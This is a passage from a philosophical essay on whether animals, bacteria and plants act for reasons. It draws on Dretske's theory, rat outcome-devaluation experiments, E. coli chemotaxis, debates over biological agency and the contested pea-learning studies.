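Cherniak's standard applies to a creature's whole set of beliefs, while Dretske's applies to one behaviour at a time, and something can meet one standard without meeting the other. The much-improved thermostat could meet Cherniak's standard if it drew enough sensible conclusions, but it would not meet Dretske's unless it could also learn. The jay meets Dretske's standard but may fail Cherniak's if its visual state does nothing except make it back away from butterflies.

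### The objection that nothing here is rational

If the jay's state leads to no inferences, it may not be a belief, and without a belief the jay has no reason for its behaviour. This would be a serious problem for Dretske. Critics can add that the jay does not understand that some responses are correct and others mistaken. They may conclude from both points that its behaviour is learned and useful but not rational in any sense.

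This objection need not assume that only creatures with language can be rational. In *Animal reasoning and proto-logic*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez describes inferences that an animal could make without words. In an example like one of his, a zebra has learned that gazelles keep away from a watering hole when a lion is there. It sees gazelles drinking, so it goes down to drink. Put into words, its reasoning would need "if" and "not", which join or modify whole sentences. Bermúdez suggests simpler substitutes. A pair of contrary ideas, such as *present* and *absent*, can partly replace "not", and a grasp of which conditions go with which can partly replace "if". The zebra can then infer the absence of a lion from the presence of gazelles. It has combined what it sees with what it already knew, whereas the jay's refusal can be a single step from a sight to a movement.

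Ruth Millikan's chapter *Styles of rationality* gives critics a similar argument. Reflexes and conditioning control much of what people and other animals do, so Millikan looks for what rationality adds. She describes two abilities. Many animals can work by trial and error in their heads, like a grey squirrel working out how to reach a bird feeder. People, perhaps alone, also collect "dead facts" that have no present use, and can notice when these contradict one another. The trained jay's behaviour is evidence of neither ability, since the jay learned about monarchs by eating one.

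Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. If the jay's state is like this, it is not a belief that could lead to different behaviour when combined with a different desire. That would weaken the comparison with Fred, who could use his belief about the beer to avoid the fridge if he were trying to stop drinking.

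The complaint about norms comes from philosophers who think rational creatures must be able to assess their reasons. Melis and Monsó propose a way to test animals for this ability. If you believe your phone is on the table, seeing that the table is empty is evidence against your belief, while learning that your glasses distort what you see only gives you a reason to trust your eyes less. They argue that an animal able to respond to the second kind of evidence would be responding to reasons reflectively, and they think experiments suggest some species can. Niederl challenges the proposal in a reply, but recommends studying more broadly how animals respond to reasons about their reasons. The jay's refusal of butterflies would not pass a test of this kind.

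### What Dretske can say in reply

One reply is that the critics rely too heavily on a contrast between reasoning and mere association. Papineau and Heyes argue in *Rational or associative?* that this contrast is unclear and distracts researchers from finding out what each animal can do. They discuss Japanese quail, which are more likely to copy another quail's way of getting food if they have seen it rewarded. A suitable theory of association might predict this behaviour, even though it looks like understanding. If the contrast is unclear, showing that the jay learned by association does not show that it had no reason.

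Proust (2006), in *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals*, doubts that human reasoning is the right model for rationality. People often invent explanations for what they have done, and experiments suggest that they seldom use formal logic to solve problems. Proust starts from control instead. An animal that relies on cognition to cope with its surroundings counts as rational as long as it can revise its strategies in response to its errors, even if a particular strategy fails. A bacterium doesn't qualify, because it keeps itself alive without cognition. Brower's jays revised their strategy after one meal, which supports Dretske's emphasis on learning, though Proust would reject explaining their behaviour with everyday talk of beliefs and desires.

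Dretske's best answer is that acting for a reason is different from reasoning about what to do. If acting for a reason always required an inference that the reason supports the act, the inferences would never end. Thinkers also draw inferences for reasons, since they accept the conclusion because of the premises. They would therefore need a further inference that the premises support the conclusion, then another to support that one, and so on. At some point, a thinker has to respond to a reason without any further inference. Lewis Carroll made a similar point in an 1895 story in which a tortoise refuses to accept a conclusion until Achilles writes down an extra premise saying that it follows from the others. When Achilles does so, the tortoise asks for another.

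The answer also applies to norms. If following a norm always required first consulting another norm about how to follow it, nobody could follow any norm. On Dretske's account, learning has given the jay's inner state the function of indicating monarchs, so the jay can get things wrong without knowing what a mistake is.

This answer defeats the claim that every reason requires an inference, but it doesn't show that a creature that never inferred anything could have reasons. A critic can say that a person's immediate responses count as rational only because the person could question them or combine them with other beliefs. Hurley's less demanding version of this idea, in *Making Sense of Animals*, is that an animal without concepts can have reasons of its own if it can try different means to the same end. One learned refusal does not show that a jay can do even this.

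It also does not show that the jay's refusal is goal-intended, since the jay may not represent the sickness it is avoiding. To test whether an animal acts on a representation of a result, experimenters have to change how much the animal wants that result and see whether its behaviour changes before it can learn a new response.

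## A rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants

A hungry rat presses a lever, and a sugar pellet drops into a tray. The natural explanation is that the rat presses because it wants sugar and has learned that pressing brings some. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a simpler explanation, in which a reward only strengthens the connection between what the animal senses and what it has just done. On this view, the sight of the lever comes to set off the pressing, and the rat need not expect anything to come of it.

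As long as the rat likes sugar, the two explanations predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ only once it no longer wants sugar.

### Testing the rat without sugar

In an outcome devaluation experiment, researchers train a rat to press a lever for sugar pellets, then take the lever away. They let the rat eat some pellets, then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, and repeat this until the rat refuses the pellets. Finally, they put the lever back and count how often the rat presses it, without delivering any pellets.

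Leaving out the sugar matters because the rat could otherwise learn during the test. A rat that expected nothing might press, get a disgusting pellet, and press less from then on. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one when no pellets came, and pressed less only after pressing delivered pellets again. If a rat presses less *before* any pellets return, it must have combined two things it learned separately: that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is now disgusting.

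Illness might also put a rat off food in general. To control for this, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave every rat two foods, one earned by pressing the lever and one free. They made some rats averse to the earned food and others to the free food. When pressing no longer delivered food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

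Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting animals fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes to drink a flavoured liquid before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they had earned by pressing than if they had drunk a different one.

### A hundred pellets or five hundred

The rats in the 1981 experiments had little practice. They earned 50 pellets at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses, according to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006). Nelson also describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams tested whether more practice would change the result. Adams made half the rats in each group averse to the pellets.

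| Training | Pellets earned | Approximate presses | Did the aversion reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press pays | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Every press pays | 500 | 500 | No |
| Most presses don't pay, training over 2 days | 100 | 500 | Yes |
| Most presses don't pay, training over 10 days | 100 | 500 | No |
| Most presses don't pay, one session after the first | 100 | 550 | Yes |
| Most presses don't pay, nine sessions after the first | 500 | 4,550 | No |
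| Nine sessions of free pellets before most of the pressing | 100, plus the free ones | 550 | No |

In the experiment where every press earned a pellet, the rats that had earned 500 pellets had learned to dislike them, just as the others had, since they too pressed less once pellets returned. Until then, their dislike made no difference to their pressing. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour a habit.

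In the table, rats that pressed about 500 times in two days still responded to devaluation, while rats that pressed that many times over ten days did not. Free pellets also made a difference, even though the rats received them when they had no lever to press. These results do not quite support the conclusion that repetition turns an act into a habit.

### Knowing what the press does

Dickinson counts behaviour as goal-directed, in the psychologists' sense, if it depends on knowledge of what it causes and on the present value of the result. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, treat the knowledge as a belief and the valuing of the result as a desire, and say an animal acts intentionally only if the two together produce the act. Devaluing the food changes the desire. Experimenters test for the belief by changing what pressing the lever causes.

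One way is to deliver food when the rat has not pressed. How much difference a press makes is then

Δ*P* = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

When Δ*P* is zero, the rat gets as much food by doing nothing as by pressing. The psychologist Lynn Hammond set Δ*P* to zero in a 1980 experiment, and the rats no longer pressed at a high rate. But Perez and Dickinson (2019) point out in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that rats with more food also spend more time eating, which leaves less time to press. They describe a better experiment from 1998 by Balleine and Dickinson. Each press had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a certain food, and so did each second without a press. Other rats got a different food when they did not press. These rats pressed more, which suggests that the rats' pressing depended on whether it affected their supply of a particular food.

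A harsher test makes pressing counterproductive. Nelson describes rats that had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers during training. The experimenters then began to deliver sugar solution from time to time, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats trained with 120 pellets per lever pressed that lever less than the other, while those trained with 360 pressed both equally.

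Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails such tests from the start. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that pecks at a light because the light has always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked, so the light stopped predicting food and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Once it stopped, food followed the light again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food *without* pecking should not have made it start again.

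Heyes and Dickinson argue that only unusual arrangements like these can show whether a belief and a desire produce an animal's behaviour. Evolution has fitted animals to their normal surroundings, so their behaviour there will look rational either way.

### When practice does not make a habit

Long training does not always produce a habit. Nelson reports that when Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several responses with more than one reward, the rats remained sensitive to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less just after drinking alcohol than just after drinking sugar solution.

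Perez and Dickinson suggest that what matters is whether the rat experiences a correlation between how fast it presses and how much food it gets. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance *n* of producing food, so the rate of food *Y* rises in proportion to the rate of pressing *B*:

*Y* = *nB*

On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an average time *t* and waits for the next press. A common formula for this is

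*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*)

where *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. For a rat that already presses quickly, *Y* is close to 1/*t*, and pressing even faster gains almost nothing. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared rats on the two schedules, matching either the chance that a press would pay or the rate at which food arrived. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats trained on ratio schedules but not in those trained on interval schedules.

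The same idea could explain why practice often produces habits. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it has little chance to notice that pressing more brings more food. A rat that moves between two levers for two foods keeps varying how much it presses each one. Rats trained this way stayed sensitive to devaluation even on interval schedules.

In Perez and Dickinson's model, a press can be partly a habit. The total strength of the tendency to press is

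*Ig* + *h*

where *g* is what the rat has learned about the effect of pressing, *h* is the strength of the habit, and *I* is 1 if the rat wants the food and 0 if it doesn't. Devaluation removes the first term and leaves the second. This fits the 1983 results, in which the ratio-trained rats pressed about as much after devaluation as the interval-trained rats did.

### Looking for habits in people

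Researchers have found it hard to produce habits in people by giving them more practice. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. But de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to induce habits, and two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also failed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the other kind of test, in which responding prevents the reward, and also failed to detect habits.

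In the two later attempts, most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had filled up on. The researchers concluded that a single day of training had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack because they knew they could keep it for later. Some may have pressed out of boredom.

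Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money. They trained 107 students, either for two blocks on one day or for 12 blocks over three days, to press keys for diamonds and gold bars that were worth the same amount. They then told the students in a message that one of these would now reduce their earnings. Most students adjusted their pressing, and extra training made no difference. Those who did not adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the message. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments and found that people who kept pressing tended to be those whose liking for the snack had fallen least.

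An animal that keeps pressing after devaluation may therefore still be pursuing a goal, if the experimenter has failed to change what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson gave a similar warning about rats. Making a rat thirsty rather than hungry should change how much it wants sugar solution, but the switch affects its pressing only if the rat has already tried the solution while thirsty.

People may still have habits but override them. In some experiments, people who had to respond very quickly fell back on a practised response that they avoided when they had more time. But the evidence is not yet consistent. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, obtained different results depending on whether they used devaluation or changed which response was correct. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, note that researchers still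 disagree about whether habits are insensitive to value by nature or because of how the brain controls them.

### Are habits done for reasons?

The overtrained rat is a problem for Dretske. Its pressing seems to meet his conditions for action, since the sight of the lever came to control the movement because that sight was correlated with a chance to get sugar. Yet the rat presses just as much once it finds sugar disgusting.

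Dretske could say that the rat has a reason, though it is now a bad one. People often act out of habit and still seem to act for a reason. When Castelfranchi's practised driver brakes at a red light, it is natural to say that the driver brakes because the light is red. The rat's habit can also be corrected. Adams's overtrained rats pressed less when the pellets returned, so the individual rat can still learn from the results of its actions, which the scarlet gilia cannot do.

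However, habits sometimes produce behaviour that the agent has no reason for. Nelson quotes somebody who meant to get the car out but stopped in the back porch to put on boots and a gardening jacket. Presumably this person had often gone through the porch to work in the garden, which would explain putting on the boots but was no reason to wear them for driving.

A bad reason must still seem to favour the act, given what the agent wants. The jay that refuses a harmless viceroy has such a reason, because its false belief would favour refusing if it were true. The rat has learned that pressing brings sugar, but even if pressing still did, that would not give the rat a reason to press, because it will not eat sugar.

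Dretske can point out that the rat's earlier liking for sugar explains why the lever now controls its pressing. But a standing order works in a similar way. Someone may have set up a monthly donation years ago and since come to despise the charity. The bank still pays because of the donor's old reasons, but the donor no longer has a reason to give. The rat's earlier learning explains its present pressing in much the same way as the electrician's work explains what the thermostat does.

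Nelson reports that when experimenters temporarily shut down part of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the animals once again pressed less for food they no longer wanted. They had evidently not forgotten what pressing brought. An overtrained rat may therefore know that pressing brings sugar, and not want sugar, without either affecting what it does.

Even before anyone devalues the sugar, the overtrained rat's pressing is not goal-intended, though it may meet Dretske's conditions. The rat wants sugar and gets it by pressing, but it would press just as much if it didn't want any. The man in the sun likewise wants to cool down but would sweat anyway. Learning from results is therefore not enough to make behaviour goal-intended, because an animal's present wants may play no part in what it has learned to do.

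The driver's case can be different, because the driver would probably keep going if a police officer waved the car through the red light. The driver's goals can then control the braking without starting it each time, because they can stop the habit. Most of the students in the money experiment showed this kind of control, if they had formed habits at all.

A rat with less training does adjust its pressing to what it wants. Butterfill would call this purposive but not "done for reasons", because a rat probably cannot think about its reasons.

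### Quail that copy only when it pays

Papineau and Heyes consider the line between mere association and reason unclear, though a rat that meets both of Dickinson's criteria may seem to have crossed it. They discuss an experiment by Akins and Zentall in which untrained quail watched another quail work a lever with either its beak or its feet. Half the watching birds saw it get food, and the other half saw it get nothing. When the birds that had seen it get food had a turn at the lever, they tended to use the same body part it had used. The other birds showed no sign of copying.

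Simple conditioning doesn't seem to explain this. While watching, a quail did nothing that a reward could strengthen. It might have learned to connect the sight of pecking with the sight of another bird eating, but that connection would not make it peck. The obvious alternative is that it reasoned, "The other bird got food by pecking, so pecking will get me food, and I want food."

Papineau and Heyes offer an explanation that doesn't require the quail to reason this way. Quail are sociable and often eat while others are eating, so the sight of another bird eating may have become rewarding. If quail also tend to mimic what they see, this reward would strengthen the urge to peck only in birds that saw the other quail get food.

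Papineau and Heyes suggest testing this by devaluation. Suppose that pecking produced red food and stepping produced green food, and the watching birds filled up on red food before their turn. A bird with only an urge to peck would peck as much as before, but a bird that expected red food would peck less. Nobody had done the experiment when they were writing. They argue that even a drop in pecking would not show that quail are rational *rather than* associative, because a learned association between pecking and red food could also produce it.

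This leaves it unclear what "rational" adds. It can't mean only using representations, since an association between pecking and red food carries the information that pecking leads to red food, and it combines with hunger much as a belief combines with a desire. If it means being able to draw every possible inference, no animal is rational, because every brain has limits. Papineau and Heyes also reject Dretske's view that the same mechanism would make behaviour less rational if it had evolved by natural selection.

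Their argument is convincing against a general contrast between reason and association, but it does not rule out a narrower contrast between acts that depend on the result the animal expects and acts that do not. If a quail pecks because it expects red food and wants it, its pecking is goal-intended, even if the expectation is an association. An urge to peck at the sight of a lever does not make the pecking goal-intended, however complicated the learning behind it.

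### Pleasure in choosing

Devaluation experiments show that what a rat wants can affect what it does, but not what wanting is. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for foods that were new to them. When the rats were later made hungry and tested while pressing produced no food, they pressed more only if they had already tried the food while hungry. Hunger alone did not make them want the food more, and they apparently had to find out how good it was when they were hungry.

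This fits the philosopher Peter Carruthers's account of desire. In *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on the book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), he argues that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built into the representation. When people consider doing something, they imagine the result, and the brain's systems for evaluating things respond with some pleasure or displeasure, which may be unconscious. This response becomes part of how they represent the result and affects what they choose.

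Most philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, and say that a pleasant experience is one that people want to have or continue. Carruthers objects that someone can enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting the job to go on or wanting to start another.

On Dretske's account, a desire is a readiness to learn from a result. Carruthers holds that desire influences the choice as it is made, which does not happen in an overtrained habit. Balleine's results with rats do not prove Carruthers right, because eating the food while hungry may have raised the rats' stored estimate of its value without their feeling any pleasure at the thought of it when they pressed the lever.

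Carruthers holds that desires can be mistaken, because pleasure carries information about how good something is for the animal. The rats that Adams and Dickinson made averse to sugar are an example. Lithium had made them ill, and sugar was still as good for them as before. When such a rat presses the lever less, it is wrong about the sugar, but it still acts on what it expects and wants.

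## Bacteria and pea plants: agency without thought?

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, is a single cell about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It has no brain with which to expect or want anything, yet it finds food at a distance. Biologists understand this behaviour better than almost any other, so it is a good case for asking whether something can be an agent without beliefs or desires.

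### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims by turning several long filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards at roughly 20 micrometres a second, which biologists call a run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs lasted about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second. After a tumble the cell set off in a new direction, on average 68° from the old one, whether or not that took it nearer to food.

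A bacterium moves towards what it needs by changing the length of its runs, rather than by turning towards it as a seedling does. Berg and Brown found that runs lasted longer when a cell happened to be swimming towards a higher concentration of an attractive chemical, while runs the other way were about as long as usual. On average, this carries the cell up the gradient, a process called chemotaxis.

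The cell might detect the gradient by comparing the concentrations at its two ends, or by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative. They quickly mixed the bacteria into a stronger solution of an attractant, so that the concentration was the same everywhere but higher than before. A comparison between the two ends would have found no difference. The cells nevertheless stopped tumbling and swam smoothly for a while, so they must have been comparing over time. Later experiments showed that an *E. coli* cell's tendency to tumble depends roughly on

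(average concentration over the last second) − (average concentration over the three seconds before)

When the difference is positive, the cell tumbles less. A much longer memory would help little, because water molecules jostle a swimming cell and turn it by about 30° in one second and 90° in ten.

The memory consists of chemical changes to the receptors. When no attractant is bound to them, the receptors keep an enzyme called CheA active. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then diffuses to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When an attractant binds, CheA becomes less active and the run continues. Meanwhile, a slower enzyme adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA active again even though the attractant is still there. Another enzyme removes methyl groups when the concentration falls. Binding therefore reflects the current concentration,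 while the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago. Mutants that cannot add methyl groups hardly ever tumble, and mutants that cannot remove them tumble almost all the time.

So the bacterium, unlike the bending seedling, has a record to compare with the present state. But that record covers only the recent past, and nothing in this mechanism represents the goal of reaching food.

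The response does not depend on whether the chemical feeds the cell. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use, such as a close relative of the sugar galactose. Mutants that could not digest galactose still swam towards it. *E. coli* also has a sensor that responds to the cell's energy supply, so what the cell gets from its surroundings can sometimes affect where it swims. But its response to galactose resembles the overtrained rat's pressing for sugar it will not eat, although the rat's pressing once depended on what it wanted.

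Adding or removing methyl groups also does not count as learning by Dretske's standard. It changes how strongly the receptors respond to a chemical, but the receptors controlled tumbling from the start and did not gain that control through the cell's experience.

A more tempting case is *E. coli*, which meets lactose before maltose as it passes through the gut. In 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported that lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose. This looks like the response of Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal that food was coming. The bacteria's response faded when the researchers kept them for hundreds of generations with lactose but no maltose. Selection changed the lineage, as it would change the scarlet gilia if the hummingbirds stayed until autumn, so on Dretske's account no single bacterium acquired a reason.

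### Neither automata nor thinkers

Biologists have disagreed about such behaviour for more than a century. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, the physiologist Jacques Loeb borrowed the idea of tropism from botany and used it to explain many movements of algae and animals as reactions to a force stronger on one side. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings also wanted mechanistic explanations, but thought animals' mechanisms were elaborations of ones already present in simpler organisms.

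In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Fermín Fulda argued that bacteria are agents even though they don't think. He rejects the modern debate's assumption that only thinkers can be agents, which would make a bacterium either a small thinker or an automaton. In his view, bacteria adapt too well to changing conditions to be mere machines, but they lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. He counts them as agents because they respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that their surroundings offer them. For *E. coli*, a rising concentration of sugar is an opportunity to feed.

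Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets out what it takes for such a system to do one thing *in order to* achieve another. If the goal had required a different act, the system would have done that instead, other things being equal. If the system had a different goal, it would have done what *that* goal required. A cheetah chasing a gazelle fits this pattern, since it would have turned left if the gazelle had. So does an amoeba hunting smaller cells, though by a quite different mechanism. *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order. Guided missiles also pursue goals flexibly, but Fulda does not count them as agents because their goals come from their designers.

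Adler's results show how limited this flexibility can be. *E. coli* swims towards an attractant it cannot digest, even though it would have to ignore the attractant to reach food. Fulda can fairly reply that the conditions need only hold other things being equal, and that a cheetah can be fooled too. But *Stentor* can try several responses, while *E. coli* has one rule about when to tumble. If both are agents, agency of this kind comes in degrees, which Fulda accepts. Bennett's test would count against explaining the bacterium's behaviour by beliefs, because a single mechanism accounts for so much of it, but this is no objection to Fulda, who does not attribute beliefs to the bacterium.

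### Staying alive, and acting as a whole

A second group of philosophers connects agency with life. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for being an agent. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and generate the standard by which its activity can succeed or fail. *E. coli* meets all three. Its chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together, its motors drive its swimming, and it will die if it does not find food. A thermostat meets none of them in the required way, because nothing it does keeps it in existence.

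*Interrogating artificial agency* explains that, on this view, a system's goals are its own because pursuing them helps to keep it alive. Álvaro Moreno, a leading defender of the approach, stresses in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that organisms can also modify the conditions they respond to. A cell can do this by moving somewhere else.

But an organism's behaviour does not always serve its survival. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and bleeding in the gut, and die soon afterwards. Males kept away from females live longer. The mating is a failure if the standard is survival. Calling it a success requires looking at how many offspring the males leave, which brings back natural selection. *What teleology (if any)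 does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* raises a related problem. Defenders of the approach say that the parts of an organism that regulate the others set its goals. But those regulating parts are partly independent of the processes that currently keep the organism going, so it is unclear where their goals come from.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use self-maintenance more modestly. They ask whether something would persist if we moved it to a random place in its normal surroundings. A free-living cell would, and so would a colony of honeybees. A heart would die unless a surgeon reconnected it, and a human gene would generally not get copied. Passing the test makes something only a candidate for having goals. They deliberately leave open whether it must also represent those goals.

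The philosopher Tyler Burge takes a third approach, which he calls primitive agency. For Burge, an organism acts if its behaviour belongs to the organism as a whole and comes from its capacity to coordinate its parts. For example, a paramecium, a single-celled creature, acts when it swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs together. Digestion does not count, because it goes on inside an animal but is not something the animal does. *E. coli*'s runs seem to qualify, since its flagella work together to carry the whole cell along. Burge does not think primitive agency requires representation. He has a demanding view of what representation is, on which a receptor may carry information about sugar without representing it.

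These accounts agree about *E. coli* for different reasons, and they can disagree about other cases. A white blood cell chases bacteria through the body, adjusting its path much as a predator does. Fulda considers this chase purposive in its own right, but Burge attributes agency only to whole organisms. None of the accounts requires an agent to represent its goal, so they can all be right that *E. coli* is an agent in a weak sense, even though its swimming is goal-directed and not goal-intended.

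### Does the word "agency" explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne think biologists would do better without the idea of "biological agency", the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that goal-directedness comes in only two kinds, which leaves nothing for the term to describe. One kind is adaptation, which natural selection explains with the help of feedback mechanisms. The other depends on mental representations of goals, which perhaps very few animals have.

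Given both glucose and lactose, *E. coli* uses the glucose first, and fully switches on its genes for digesting lactose only when glucose runs low. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe this as a system with two stable states, where conditions determine which one it is in, rather than as a choice. A layer of fluid heated from below also switches between patterns of flow, and they see no way to call the bacterium's behaviour agency without saying the same of the fluid's. They also doubt that anyone could test the claim that an organism *as a whole* causes something, because an experimenter cannot change the whole without also changing at least one of its parts.

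In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstand what the word "agency" is for. He compares agency to photosynthesis, which consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. Nobody concludes from this that photosynthesis is unreal or that the word is useless. Ball likewise sees agency as something for biologists to explain by mechanisms, and thinks it is compatible with those explanations. He adds that natural selection cannot explain everything that DiFrisco and Gawne use it to explain. It can explain why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, or which way the hare will turn.

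The two sides had moved little by 2026. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne had criticised, says in Quanta Magazine that organisms' agency results from natural physical processes and involves no conscious desire or intention. She considers its existence a testable hypothesis. DiFrisco maintains that nobody can test whether organisms devise their own goals unless the organisms can report what is in their minds. Okasha suspects that "agency" is often a fancy synonym for the ability to respond flexibly. Henry Potter wants a scientific theory of agency and thinks the way forward is to find measurable indicators of its different dimensions. *Mind Everywhere*, another 2026 defence, defines an agent as any system able to promote its goals, and such systems may include single cells and social groups.

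Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. Talk of goals can be useful shorthand, even for things that have none, and can suggest what to investigate next. But it can also mislead, as when biologists thought the role of worker bees was to serve their queen, which kept them from seeing how much the workers control her.

Ball is right that something can be real even if a mechanism produces it. But photosynthesis is more than a label because the plants and bacteria that do it share a good deal of chemistry. Nobody has yet shown that a swimming bacterium and a fleeing hare share anything comparable. If we already know how methyl groups affect CheA, calling the bacterium an agent does not help us predict when it will tumble.

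But DiFrisco and Gawne's division has its own gap. The overtrained rat's lever pressing fits neither kind, because the rat's present wants play no part in it and natural selection did not produce this particular behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne could reasonably count learning as another feedback mechanism, but that would put the rat in the same class as the bacterium and hide the difference that matters most to Dretske.

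### Training peas with wind and light

Dretske excludes plants because, as far as he knew, they do not learn. If a plant did learn by association, he might have to grant that it grows as it does for a reason.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported that pea seedlings can learn in this way. Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe, with a fan and a blue lamp that the researchers could place on either arm. The seedlings had three training sessions a day for three days. In each session the fan blew for 90 minutes, and the lamp came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. The fan and lamp were always on the same arm for some seedlings and always on opposite arms for others. The researchers kept changing which arm had the lamp, so the fan was the best guide to where the light would appear.

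On the fourth day, the seedlings reached the fork. All 19 control seedlings, which had neither wind nor light, grew into the arm where the lamp had last shone. The other 26 had only the fan, placed so that their training would lead them into the opposite arm. Eight of the 13 trained with the fan and lamp together grew towards the fan, while 9 of the 13 trained with them apart grew away from it. In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, most of those trained and tested in the daytime part of their daily cycle again followed the fan, but those trained at other times did not.

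The result is open to doubt. In the first experiment, 17 of the 26 seedlings grew the way their training predicted. If seedlings grew at random, at least that many would do so about one time in twelve. The trained seedlings did differ strikingly from the controls, which all grew the other way, but that could be because wind interferes with a seedling's tendency to bend towards the last light, leaving it to grow at random. The researchers had checked that the fan neither attracted nor repelled seedlings when both arms were lit, but this does not rule out such interference.

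Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, pointed out this possibility and repeated the experiment with more plants. The result is based on 203 of the 320 seedlings in the four main groups. Most of the rest had grown too fast or too slowly to be at the fork on the right day. An observer who did not know how each plant had been treated recorded which arm it entered. In the original study, the two experimenters did the scoring themselves.

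Markel found no significant difference between trained seedlings with a fan and controls without one, in either kind of training. Differences as large as those in the data would arise by chance at least a third of the time. Unexpectedly, the controls showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. With so little reliable bending, learning was harder to detect, and Markel could not properly test whether wind interferes with bending.

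The original researchers responded to this weakness in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020). They argued that an animal cannot learn that a bell means food unless food reliably makes it salivate, and in Markel's set-up light did not reliably make the peas bend. They suspected that stray light from neighbouring mazes was the cause. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) accepted that the plants had stood closer together but argued that most of their light still came from the lamps in their own mazes. Markel found the original controls harder to explain, because a single hour of light appeared to determine where every seedling grew many hours later, even after earlier light from the other side. An hour of light barely starts the bending in thale cress, and in these mazes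 the light came mostly from above.

Cvrčková and a colleague (2021), in *Associative learning in plants*, suggested another possible cause. The original seedlings had grown under white fluorescent tubes before training, while Markel's had grown under red and blue lamps, and early light can affect how plants respond later. The two studies also used different varieties of pea. They left the question of learning open, but noted that if the effect depends so heavily on growing conditions, its importance to plants in nature is doubtful.

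Later attempts have not resolved the matter. At the University of Murcia, Aditya Ponkshe, Paco Calvo and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment. According to MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants*, they ended up with a list of 11 problems that anyone trying it would have to solve, from transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as a failure. *Debunking a myth* reports that a review of earlier plant experiments, most of them from the 1960s, found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

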